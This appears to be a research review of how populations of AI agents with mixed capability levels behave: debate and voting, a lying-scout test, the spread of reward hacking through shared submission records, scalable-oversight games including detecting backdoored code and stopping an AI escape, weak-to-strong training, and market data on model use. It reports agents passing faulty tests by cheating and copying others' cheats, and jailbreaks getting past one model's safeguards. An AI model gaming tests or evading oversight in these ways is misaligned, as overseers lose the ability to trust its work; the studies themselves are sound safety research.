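On MMLU, a group of two weaker Llama agents and one stronger GPT agent scored 68.0%. That was ten points more than three Llama agents scored but almost 15 fewer than GPT alone, so a user who already had GPT would have done better to use it by itself.

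Whether debate helped depended on the group's weak members. With two Llama agents, debate improved on the initial vote by 3.0 points on MMLU and 4.4 in mathematics, presumably because Llama could often identify a better argument. With two Mistral agents, debate did worse than the initial vote by 7.0 and 2.4 points. But a group with one agent of each kind gained 5.6 and 3.4 points, so a wide capability gap wasn't always harmful.

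The type of question mattered too. Before any debate, the group with two Mistral agents scored about 17 points below GPT alone on MMLU but only three points below it in mathematics. The weak members probably outvoted GPT less often in mathematics, because two wrong calculations seldom give the same number, while two weak models often pick the same wrong option out of four. On a third test, of common sense, debate lowered the scores of all ten groups that Wynn and colleagues tried, including those whose members were all the same model.

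Agents that changed their answers went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Agents were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other agent shared it, and some that kept it in the first round of revision abandoned it in the second. Wynn and colleagues tried telling the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer and nothing for agreement, but this didn't help and in many cases made the results worse.

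This is discouraging for a mixed ward, because two large models among eight small ones would be the isolated minority whenever the small ones shared a mistake. But the three models are old and come from different makers, so the results can't separate the effect of a capability gap from differences in how readily each maker's model defers to others.

### Teams with a weak coordinator or weak workers

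Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* by mixing strong and weak models from the same maker. (This is a different team from the Kim and colleagues who measured correlated errors.) The task was to find information across many web pages. In some teams, a coordinator divided the work among other agents and combined their findings. In others, the agents debated as equals and voted.

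Among the teams with a coordinator, strong workers under a weak coordinator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three makers' models. That makes sense for a search task, because a coordinator can't combine facts that its workers failed to find. With Anthropic's models, the weak coordinator and strong workers solved 42% of tasks, compared with 32% for an all-strong team. With OpenAI's and Google's models, this mix did worse than an all-strong team. Each score comes from 50 to 100 tasks, so a ten-point lead for only one of the three makers could be due to chance.

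Mixed teams of equals did better. With OpenAI's models, they solved 53% of tasks, compared with 50% for all-strong teams. The figures were 47% and 37% with Anthropic's models, and 42% and 43% with Google's. In a wider set of 13 mixed teams, some of which combined models from different makers, those with a coordinator scored an average of 12.6 points below their all-strong counterparts, and those that debated scored 2.0 points above. Kim and colleagues attribute most of that small gain to the stronger model in each team.

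These results are more favorable to mixing than those of Wynn and colleagues, perhaps because the weaker models were better. They included Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-5 nano, which can follow a sound argument far more reliably than Mistral-7B. The task could also explain the difference, since an agent that finds the right web page can show it to the others instead of only arguing for its answer.

Kim and colleagues also compared team structures using uniform teams. A single agent failed on 53% of tasks. Teams whose members worked separately, with their answers simply joined at the end, failed on 63%, while teams with a coordinator or a debate did about as well as the single agent. The paper's introduction also reports that separate agents amplify errors 17.2 times and coordinated ones 4.4 times. These figures are estimates from the text of the agents' logs, not measures of how often the final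 answers were wrong.

Adding agents brought little benefit on tasks that a single agent already solved more than about 45% of the time. As models improve, single agents will pass that level on more tasks, and teams will help less, whatever models they combine.

None of this measures safety directly. A weak coordinator that can combine its workers' findings might still fail to notice that one of them had done something harmful.

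### Pooling facts and spotting lies

In the debates, every agent saw the same question. In practice, each agent may hold facts that the others lack, so a weak agent can be the only one that knows the decisive fact. Anthropic tested this with hidden-profile tasks about hiring, investing and buying property. Four agents discussed two options and then voted. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, and the facts that favoured the right one were spread among them.

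Groups of four Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other Claude models did so between 17% and 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. A group was correct only if at least three of its four agents voted correctly. Four agents tossing coins would achieve that 31% of the time, so discussion helped the weaker models little or not at all.

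Each group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how a mixed group would perform. Two simple assumptions give very different estimates. If a group succeeds only when every member independently does its part, the 85% success rate for Mythos 5 implies that each agent does its part about 96% of the time, and the 36% rate for the best of the weaker models implies about 77%. Three Mythos 5 agents and one weaker agent would then succeed in about 69% of cases, and two of each in 55%. But if a strong agent can draw out what the others know by asking, one Mythos 5 agent might bring a weak group close to 85%. It would still have to persuade at least two of the other three members to get a majority.

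Groups can also fail because their members are too trusting. In Anthropic's other test, one agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of it, and one lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but it could find out, because the liar's reports would eventually contradict those of the honest scouts.

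Newer models were harder to fool. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5's decisions stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62%. In a mixed population, a liar would therefore do best to target the weaker agents, which could then unknowingly pass false information to the strong agents. A strong agent with only one weak informant would have nothing to check that informant's report against.

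The scouts followed a script, though, so the test didn't measure how well a strong agent could deceive a weak one. A capable liar could keep its story consistent, or lie only about things that no other scout could see. The test also didn't include a second listener that might have warned the first.

Making agents more suspicious wouldn't solve both problems. An agent that discounts any report the majority contradicts will catch more lies, but it will also dismiss a lone agent that has the decisive fact. This could be especially hard to avoid in a mixed group. A weak agent makes more mistakes, so a strong one has good reason to doubt it when it disagrees with everyone else, but in a hidden-profile task the weak agent may be right in just those cases. Asking for the evidence behind a report would be safer than judging it by the sender's ability.

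### How cheating spreads

Agents can also influence one another without argument, by leaving their work where others can see it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this spreads reward hacking, or getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one test that required a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Agents were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Making the faulty test pass counted as cheating.

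When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Lone agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and agents in a team whose instructions omitted it cheated in 4 of 68.

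When the record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record still cheated. The rejected code still showed them how to pass a test that they couldn't pass without cheating.

Cheating also carried over to new work. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference almost disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so restarting agents between tasks could reduce this carryover.

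The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, counting each agent once per round, but about four fifths of these ran on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. The table shows how often three OpenAI models cheated in an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record.

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

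These differences don't follow capability in any obvious way. GPT-4.1 is much older than the other two models, but it cheated least before seeing a cheat and ranked between them afterwards. The two newer models belong to the same generation, yet their cheating rates differed by 38 points after they saw one accepted cheat. Cheating also spread to two open models with 8 billion parameters. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

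A strong model doesn't necessarily resist copying cheats. Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier strong model from the same company, copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Vaid suggests that models may differ partly because of their alignment training. A model may also copy rarely because it can't carry out the cheat, which could make some weak agents look more honest than they are. In a mixed team, a strong agent that worked out a cheat would give weaker ones a method they might not have found themselves.

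Vaid tested how far cheating would spread from a single agent, using 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and the record didn't mark any submission as accepted. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the rate of spread depends heavily on the task.

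All the agents that could choose whether to cheat ran on the same model, so the networks don't show what a mix of capability levels would do. Vaid also planted 64 honest agents that never cheated in each network, a quarter of the total. When these stayed silent, cheating still reached 30%. When they posted warnings that the test was faulty, cheating was 12% after the same number of rounds. The silent agents' failures may even have encouraged cheating, since in a separate experiment 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, and none did when the record was empty.

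A few reliable agents in a mixed population would therefore protect the others mainly by warning them, and they would have to do it early. In smaller teams, a warning held cheating to 20% of agents when the record hadn't marked the cheat as accepted, but 82% cheated despite the same warning when it had. In a ward where an automatic check approves each device's work within seconds, even a strong model that noticed the fault might post its warning too late.

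## Tests of weaker systems overseeing stronger ones

People can't reliably check the work of a system much more capable than they are, so researchers hope that other AI systems will help. If people can understand and test a small model, they might use it to check a somewhat larger one, which, if it passes, could check a still larger one. This approach needs systems at every capability level between people and the strongest system, and scaling every system to the same level would remove them.

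The capability gap also makes each overseer worse at its job. The experiments measure how much worse, and whether several small gaps harm oversight less than one large gap.

### The chain of overseers

*Chaining God* (Armstrong, 2008) summarises Armstrong's 2007 manuscript, which proposes a chain of progressively lesser intelligences from a superintelligent AI down to humans, with trustworthiness checked at each step. The AI at the top predicts the likely consequences of a moral system, and people decide whether those consequences are acceptable. Armstrong thinks people are poor at predicting consequences but good at judging them. In a seminar abstract, he described the method as replacing the hard problem of making an AI friendly with the somewhat easier one of knowing whether to trust it.

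*AGI Chaining*, by TerminalAwareness, Kaj_Sotala and Alex_Altair, sets out a response to failures in a chain of AI systems. If any system in the chain declares itself or another untrustworthy, people collect diagnostic information and start again from scratch. The plan has no remedy for a failure that nobody notices. It is also slow, because each new system can be only as advanced as its predecessor can understand, so a developer in a race would be tempted to skip links.

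Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an organisation in which members at different capability levels operate at the same time. Developers first give an enhancement to a few members, and a panel of unenhanced members studies the effects before anyone else receives it. The reviewers are only slightly less capable than the members they review, and if the enhancement corrupts its recipients, they are still a small minority.

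Bostrom imagines a hierarchy for continuous checks in which each level supervises a somewhat more capable one, with the least capable level, humans, holding the most authority. If each level has half as many members as the one it supervises, 100 workers need 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … supervisors, which never adds up to more than 100. Supervision would therefore at most double the cost, and less capable supervisors could be cheaper to run.

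Bostrom's supervisors can see everything their subordinates do, and can pause them or restore an earlier version. He thinks these powers might keep the hierarchy stable even though every supervisor is weaker than the systems it supervises, but he is unsure. Developers can validate their tests only on systems they already have, and then must apply them to more capable ones. The hierarchy's extra parts may also fail in new ways.

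### From a capability gap to a chance of success

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn a gap between two players into a prediction. The weaker side's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

Equal players each have an expected score of 50%. The weaker side's expected score is 36% at a gap of 100 points, 24% at 200, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, applied this formula to games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat the oversight. They had up to 14 models play both roles and rated each model separately in each role. They compared these ratings with the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

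In their model, a player's rating in a game stays flat until the player has the minimum general ability needed to play. It then rises linearly with general ability, and flattens again once more ability no longer helps. For example, two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even if one has greater general ability. A very small overseer may therefore be useless, and a 400-point gap in general ability can produce a gap of more or less than 400 points in a particular game.

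The table shows the four games. The last column shows the estimated success rate of oversight at a general gap of 400 points, using whatever number of steps works best.

| Game | Overseer's task | More capable overseers | More capable opponents | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden enemy | Do much better | Do better | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks the correct side | Do better | Do about the same | 51.7% |
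| Backdoor Code | Detect a hidden fault in a program | Do slightly better | Do much better | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | Do better | Do about the same | 9.4% |

At this capability gap, a debate judge does little better than chance. Debate has by far the highest success rate of the games, but a judge that picked a side at random would be right half the time, while random play almost never wins the other games.

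All four figures come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The weakest model had a general rating of 1103 and the strongest, a version of GPT-4o, had 1377, so no two models were more than 274 points apart. The models are also far behind today's, and the games are artificial. In Backdoor Code, for example, more capable opponents won more often because they produced a working fault more often, not because they were better at hiding it.

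More capable overseers did better in all four games, so a trustworthy overseer as capable as its opponent would be preferable to a weaker one. The reason to use a weaker overseer is that people may have better grounds for trusting it. The games can't test whether they do, because Engels and colleagues assigned each model its side in the prompt.

### Many small steps or one large one

Suppose a chain has four steps and each succeeds 90% of the time. If failures are independent, the whole chain succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Whether this is better than a single large step depends on the total capability gap the four steps cover.

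Engels and colleagues derive a formula for the simplest case, in which a point of general rating is worth one point in the game to both sides. Let D be the total gap, n the number of equal steps, and a the overseer's advantage in rating points when it faces an equally capable opponent. The chance that every step succeeds is

p(n) = [1 + 10^((D/n − a)/400)]^(−n)

An overseer that wins 90% of the time has an advantage of about 382 points in the game. The table compares four steps at that success rate with a single step across the same total gap, calculated with the formula.

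| Climb per step | Total climb | Four steps | One step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 400 points | 66% | 62% |
| 200 points | 800 points | 66% | 22% |
| 300 points | 1,200 points | 66% | 5% |

The intermediate levels add almost nothing when the total capability gap is small, but make a large difference when it is wide. They do so only because each row assumes a game that favours the overseer more than the game in the row above. The advantage the overseer needs over an equally capable system rises from 482 points in the first row to 682 in the last.

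Engels and colleagues prove that, in a game where equally strong players each have an even chance of winning, a single step is more likely to succeed than a chain of smaller ones. One step of 400 points succeeds 9% of the time, two steps of 200 succeed 6% of the time, and four steps of 100 succeed less than 2% of the time. The chain does worse because every step has to succeed, and even a tiny step fails about half the time.

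Too many steps can also reduce the chance of successful oversight when the game favours the overseer. With an advantage of 400 points and a total gap of 800, the formula gives 9% for one step, 33% for four and 27% for eight. In their fitted games, Engels and colleagues found that the best number of steps rises with the gap in Mafia, Debate and Wargames. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best over a middle range of gaps and one step is best at larger gaps, because opponents gain more from capability than overseers do. Adding levels to a population therefore helps only with some oversight tasks, and a designer would do well to first find a task that favours the overseer.

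The assumption of independent failures may be too optimistic. An overseer that passed its own check could still have a small flaw that makes it worse at checking the next system. If the four steps succeeded 90%, 85%, 80% and 75% of the time, the chain would succeed only 46% of the time. Engels and colleagues note that errors could compound like this or shrink along the way. Their experiments test one step at a time, so they don't show which happens.

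*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) presents a formal objection to the whole approach. A supervisor from a strictly weaker class of systems can inspect only a limited part of a stronger system's behaviour, so some faults can always escape it. A series of certificates, each valid at one moment, also cannot provide a lasting guarantee. Like the proofs by Franco and Gershenson, these results rule out certainty but give little information about how often checks succeed in practice. They also imply that a system needs a new check whenever it changes, so a long chain requires more checking.

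### Training a strong model on a weak model's answers

Overseers can also influence a stronger system by helping to train it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2018 proposal called recursive reward modelling, in which models that predict human preferences give feedback to other models. As these evaluators become more capable, they help to train more capable systems.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied whether a strong model can learn from a weaker one and still outperform it. The weak model labels the training examples, the strong model learns from those labels, and researchers compare the two. The strong model can end up more accurate than the weak one.

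Suppose a weak model labels 1,000 alarms, gets 200 wrong, and a strong model is trained on those labels. If the mistakes follow no pattern, the strong model can't learn to repeat them, but it can learn the rule behind the other 800 labels. If the weak model always misreads the same kind of alarm, the strong model may learn to do so too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) identifies the weak model's quality as a main limit and warns that too much training makes the strong model fit the weak model's errors. It also proves that, for some prediction tasks and under certain assumptions, the strong model outperforms the weak one by at least as much as the two disagree.

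That result depends on its assumptions. It also creates a practical problem for the overseer, because the student improves on its teacher by giving answers the teacher would have marked wrong. Researchers with an answer key can see that these answers are improvements, but a weak overseer without one can't tell them apart from new mistakes.

Strong models trained on weak models' labels still did worse than models trained on correct answers, and newer work tries to close this gap by ignoring bad labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict whether the strong model can already answer a question without the weak label. The classifier worked to some extent on types of tasks it wasn't trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak teachers and tries to identify the reliable ones when new data differ from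 their training data. *Trust Functions* (2026) learns when to trust a weak teacher and calls the result "near-lossless".

These methods make weak supervision more useful for teaching skills. But the selective method has a drawback as oversight, because it uses the strong model's own knowledge to determine when to disregard the overseer. This is reasonable if the strong model is honest but badly taught, though it offers much less protection if the model's goals are the problem.

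### Debate with a weaker judge

In debate, two equally capable AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a person or weaker model decides which one is right. Researchers hope that judging an argument is easier than finding the answer. They usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single strong system argues for one answer.

Early experiments gave debaters a text that the judge couldn't see, so debate could help just by revealing evidence. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed that advantage. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge that could see the problem and the solution decided whether the solution was correct. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how much debate raised the judge's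 score compared with consultancy. The score averages the judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

| Strong model and judge | Strong model alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | +14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | +1.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | +14.0 points |
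| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | +15.7 points |

The first three pairs worked on programming and the last two on logic. Both systems in each pair come from the same maker, so they differ mainly in capability. The size of the capability gap doesn't predict how much debate helps. The first and third pairs have almost the same gap, but debate clearly helped only the first. With a simpler prompt, the first pair's gain was 7.3 points.

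Elasky and colleagues found that debate worked in three of five critic-judge pairs, where judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 points less often. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims itself. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and judges did much less checking after seeing a critic's argument. With only five pairs, it is still a hypothesis that these differences explain why debate worked.

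Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which used a judge's verdicts as rewards to train a stronger model, found that an extra rebuttal helped when the judge was weak. The rebuttal raised accuracy with a weakened judge almost to the level of a standard judge without one. It did not help the standard judge. A rebuttal may matter more during training than in a single test, because the stronger model has repeated chances to learn which arguments persuade its judge.

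A very weak judge may find any dispute between strong systems hard to follow. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested an alternative to debate in which GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 worked through their disagreement step by step and gave the judge the result. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of advisers. Having the advisers cooperate also removes the adversarial check that Drexler relies on.

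People seem to benefit from debate too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it, but consultancy did not help them.

AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. If a chain of overseers began with a model like Gemma, whose judgement people had checked, listening to stronger systems could destroy that judgement.

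The contrast between people and AI is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Carro and colleagues arranged for about half the human judges to start with a false belief about the topic, so the group had plenty of room to improve. Even after the debate, the human judges were far less accurate than GPT-5.2. When prompts gave half the AI judges false beliefs as well, the AI judges started near 50% accuracy, and debate significantly improved two of the five commercial models. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o from 54% to 61%.

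### When overseer and overseen share blind spots

An overseer that is capable enough for its task can still miss important faults in the system it oversees because it has the same faults. Capable models tend to make similar mistakes, and Goel and colleagues found that the weak models they tested shared most of the strong models' mistakes.

Adding levels of oversight doesn't help with mistakes that every overseer misses. Suppose all available overseers miss the same 10% of a strong system's harmful mistakes, and each independently catches 60% of the rest. One overseer then misses 46% of the mistakes, four together miss about 12%, and adding more can't bring the figure below 10%.

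A chain may even make shared blind spots more likely. Small steps are easiest to arrange with successive models from one developer, which often learn from similar data. If each model also helps to train the next, a consistent mistake in the first can pass up the chain, and every later overseer will approve it. Using another developer's model might reduce the overlap, but people would have to establish separately that they can trust it.

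Weak overseers can still be useful despite this objection. In the successful pairs that Elasky and colleagues tested, the judge came from the same maker as the system it judged, but it still rejected more wrong solutions after a critic pointed out problems. The critic was the same model as the proposer. A model can catch its own mistakes when it checks a finished solution, so shared training doesn't mean every error goes unnoticed. But these were programming and logic problems with definite answers, where a judge can test a critic's claim. A mistaken value judgement that both systems share would be much harder to expose.

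Carro and colleagues also compared panels of AI judges that discussed a debate before giving their verdicts. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 51% to 48% during the discussion. In panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it rose from 58% to 64%. Judges in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than a wrong one in the uniform panels, but more likely to give up a wrong answer in the mixed panels. Enlarging the panels from three judges to seven made no significant difference.

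The models in the mixed panels differed in both developer and capability, and Carro and colleagues also gave their panel members different personas, so the differences in capability may have contributed nothing. Engels and colleagues didn't separate the effects of developer and capability either, because they fitted a single line for each role in a game to models from five companies. A useful next experiment would hold the Elo gap fixed and compare an overseer from the opponent's own model family with one from another developer.

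## The mix of models in actual use

A chain of overseers needs models at many capability levels, and these are already on the market. Databricks, a software company that tracks its business customers' use of AI, lists several current tiers from each leading maker, including Fable, Opus and Sonnet from Anthropic and Astra, Sol and Luna from OpenAI, as well as older models that customers still use. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, add further levels below the best of these. Nobody chose the mix of models in use at the end of 2026 for safety. It depends largely on price and changes from week to week.

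### Cheap models carry most of the traffic

Much of the public data comes from gateways, services that pass developers' requests on to models from many makers. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah et al., 2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens from one gateway, OpenRouter, and found that open-weight models handled about a third of the traffic by late 2025. On a gateway run by the web company Vercel, their share was 56% in August 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*) and above 70% by October (heise online, 2026). Databricks' business customers started later, but their open-weight share rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

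Price explains much of this. On Vercel's gateway in August, open-weight models had 56% of the tokens but only 14% of the estimated spending. Proprietary models had the other 44% of the tokens and 86% of the spending, so their average token cost about eight times as much:

(86/44) / (14/56) ≈ 7.8

Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that the average token price on the gateway fell by 23.2% that month.

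Open-weight models aren't necessarily weak, so these shares are a poor guide to capability. OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* are a better one because they list individual models. In the week to 7 December 2026, the ten most used models processed 147 trillion tokens. Five models with "Flash" in their names, a label for faster and cheaper versions, accounted for 79% of that, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 7%.

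Cheap models aren't always small. The free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, was ninth on the list. Among the open-weight models that Aubakirova and colleagues studied, those with fewer than 15 billion parameters were losing share. Developers seem to want the most capable model they can get at a low price, rather than the least capable one that suffices.

The cheap tier is also much less varied than the number of available models suggests. Two versions of a single model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, processed 62% of the top ten's tokens. In Wakeling and Bak's neural-network experiments, the easiest population to exploit was a large group of identical weak agents with one slightly better agent among them. A market with a few strong models and one dominant cheap model could resemble that population, even though it would count as mixed.

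None of these figures is a count of agents, and one agent that reasons at length can use as many tokens as hundreds that answer briefly. The gateways' data also leaves out customers who buy directly from a model's maker. The strong models' share of all AI use is probably larger than their share in this data.

### Sending routine steps to cheaper models

A single agent system can also combine models of different capability levels. With cost-based routing, a developer can have a large model plan a job, let a small one carry out the routine steps, and call the large one again if something goes wrong. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), an analysis of the open-model market, predicts that open models will take a growing share of repetitive automation for similar cost reasons.

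Suppose a job has 20 steps, and a step costs 8 cents on the large model and 1 cent on the small one, roughly the price ratio on Vercel's gateway. Using the large model throughout costs $1.60. Sending 16 routine steps to the small model reduces the total to 48 cents, a saving of 70%.

Routing can save money even if the small model often fails. If the small model costs 1 cent per step and the large model costs 8 cents, trying the small model first has an expected cost of 1 + 8p cents, where p is the probability that it gets the step wrong and the large model has to redo it. This is less than 8 cents as long as p is below 87.5%, so a developer who looked only at cost would try the small model first on any step that it gets right more than one time in eight.

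That calculation assumes that someone notices every failure at no cost. Unnoticed failures aren't counted as a cost, so the savings look largest where checking is weakest. Routing resembles the policy of using the least capable system for each task, but it chooses models by price, and a cheap, routine step can still be dangerous to get wrong. Reading web pages, for example, is an obvious job for a small model, but in Anthropic's test with a lying scout, the company's weaker models were easier to fool.

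The mix can also change without anyone deciding that it should. According to *Demand for LLMs* (2025), OpenRouter lets developers name fallback models that take over in specified circumstances. If a strong model becomes unavailable, its work can pass to a weaker one within moments. If thousands of applications share a fallback, they will all switch to it at once, which could overload it.

### The gap lasts but the levels rise

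A stable mix would need some models to stay weak, but in practice cheap models soon match the best earlier ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index from Artificial Analysis. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier.

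Other estimates of the lag differ because they use different tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at hacking ability, while *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

| What is compared | Lag behind the best proprietary models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, October 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
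| General capability, from January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 3 December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking ability | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Models that run on one gaming graphics card, 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than they would on new work. Epoch AI similarly expects the lag in real use to be somewhat longer than benchmarks show for models small enough to run on a gaming graphics card costing less than $2,500.

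The same thing happens within one company's range. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's capability index, and its smallest version, GPT-5 nano, scored 141.0. In March 2026, their successors scored 156.1 and 146.2. Both scores rose, but the gap stayed at nine to ten points. The new nano model scored slightly above Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic's largest model the previous August, though the difference is well within the margin of error. The frontier has since moved much further. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

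Raschka's figures show what this would mean for the hospital ward. Suppose that in early September the ward ran two devices on Fable 5.1, then newly released, and eight on a weaker open-weight model. By December the hospital has three obvious options:

- If it upgrades only the eight cheaper devices, to Kimi K3.1 Pro, all ten are at about the same level and the mix is gone.
- If it also moves the two stronger devices to Fable 5.2, which scores 368, it restores a gap of 31 points. But the eight "weak" devices are now about as capable as the strong ones were in September.
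- If it upgrades nothing, it keeps its mix, but it has to turn down better models that may cost no more.

A rule requiring a mix must therefore specify whether to maintain a capability gap between models or a fixed capability level. The gap matters most for exploitation, but a rule that preserved only the gap would let the dangers of misuse and of damage from faulty systems grow, because the fixed level matters more for those.

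Competition discourages companies from keeping models at a fixed capability level. Interconnects describes the best closed models as continually opening up valuable new tasks, while open models catch up on the old ones and make them much cheaper. A company that kept its small models at last year's level would get less capability for its money than its competitors. The farmers in Brock and Hommes's market had a similar reason to abandon a stabilising mix.

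The gap itself may not last either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take people. It puts the open models' lag at 4.4 months and the doubling time for closed models at 5.5 months, so at any moment closed models can handle tasks about

2^(4.4/5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long. But Mozilla also finds that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, and the difference between the two groups would disappear. Epoch AI's index points the other way, with a gap that widened slightly from seven points to eight. Trends fitted to a few releases are a poor basis for a forecast, but they do show that a safety policy can't take the present gap for granted.

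### Cheap models in attackers' hands

Misuse is a problem for the argument that weak systems are less dangerous. An attacker needs only a model good enough to break into a poorly defended system, and a cheap model can make far more attempts for the same money.

The lower tier can now do more than repeat simple attacks. In a controlled test described by Bogaart and colleagues, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, working backwards from security fixes that hadn't yet reached users. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against protected Claude models. These researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM's maker, but a US government centre also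 assessed the model and judged it the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

A capability gap did help defenders for a while. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, it gave access only to trusted defenders. They found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. About five months after the announcement, Fasano and colleagues concluded that similarly capable models had arrived elsewhere. The benefit came from defenders having a stronger model than attackers, which is different from having strong and weak agents side by side, and it lasted only as long as that lead.

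### What petrol prices show

There is very little field data on whether mixed populations are safer, and the best-known result addresses a slightly different question. *Who Leads and Who Collects* discusses this result, which comes from a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues (2024). In local markets with two stations, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

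The study compared stations with and without pricing software, so the difference between markets with one adopter and markets with two doesn't show that mixing good and poor software protects customers. A station without a program may change its prices more slowly or fail to respond to its competitor's signals, whereas a station with a weak program may react quickly and reliably enough to collude. In the laboratory, a small language model and a large one kept prices almost as high as two large ones did.

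The result is better evidence about how widely a technology spreads. If software is harmless with one adopter but harmful with two, a regulator who studied the first adopters would conclude that it was safe and miss the harm that appeared later. The same could happen with AI agents, whatever their capability.

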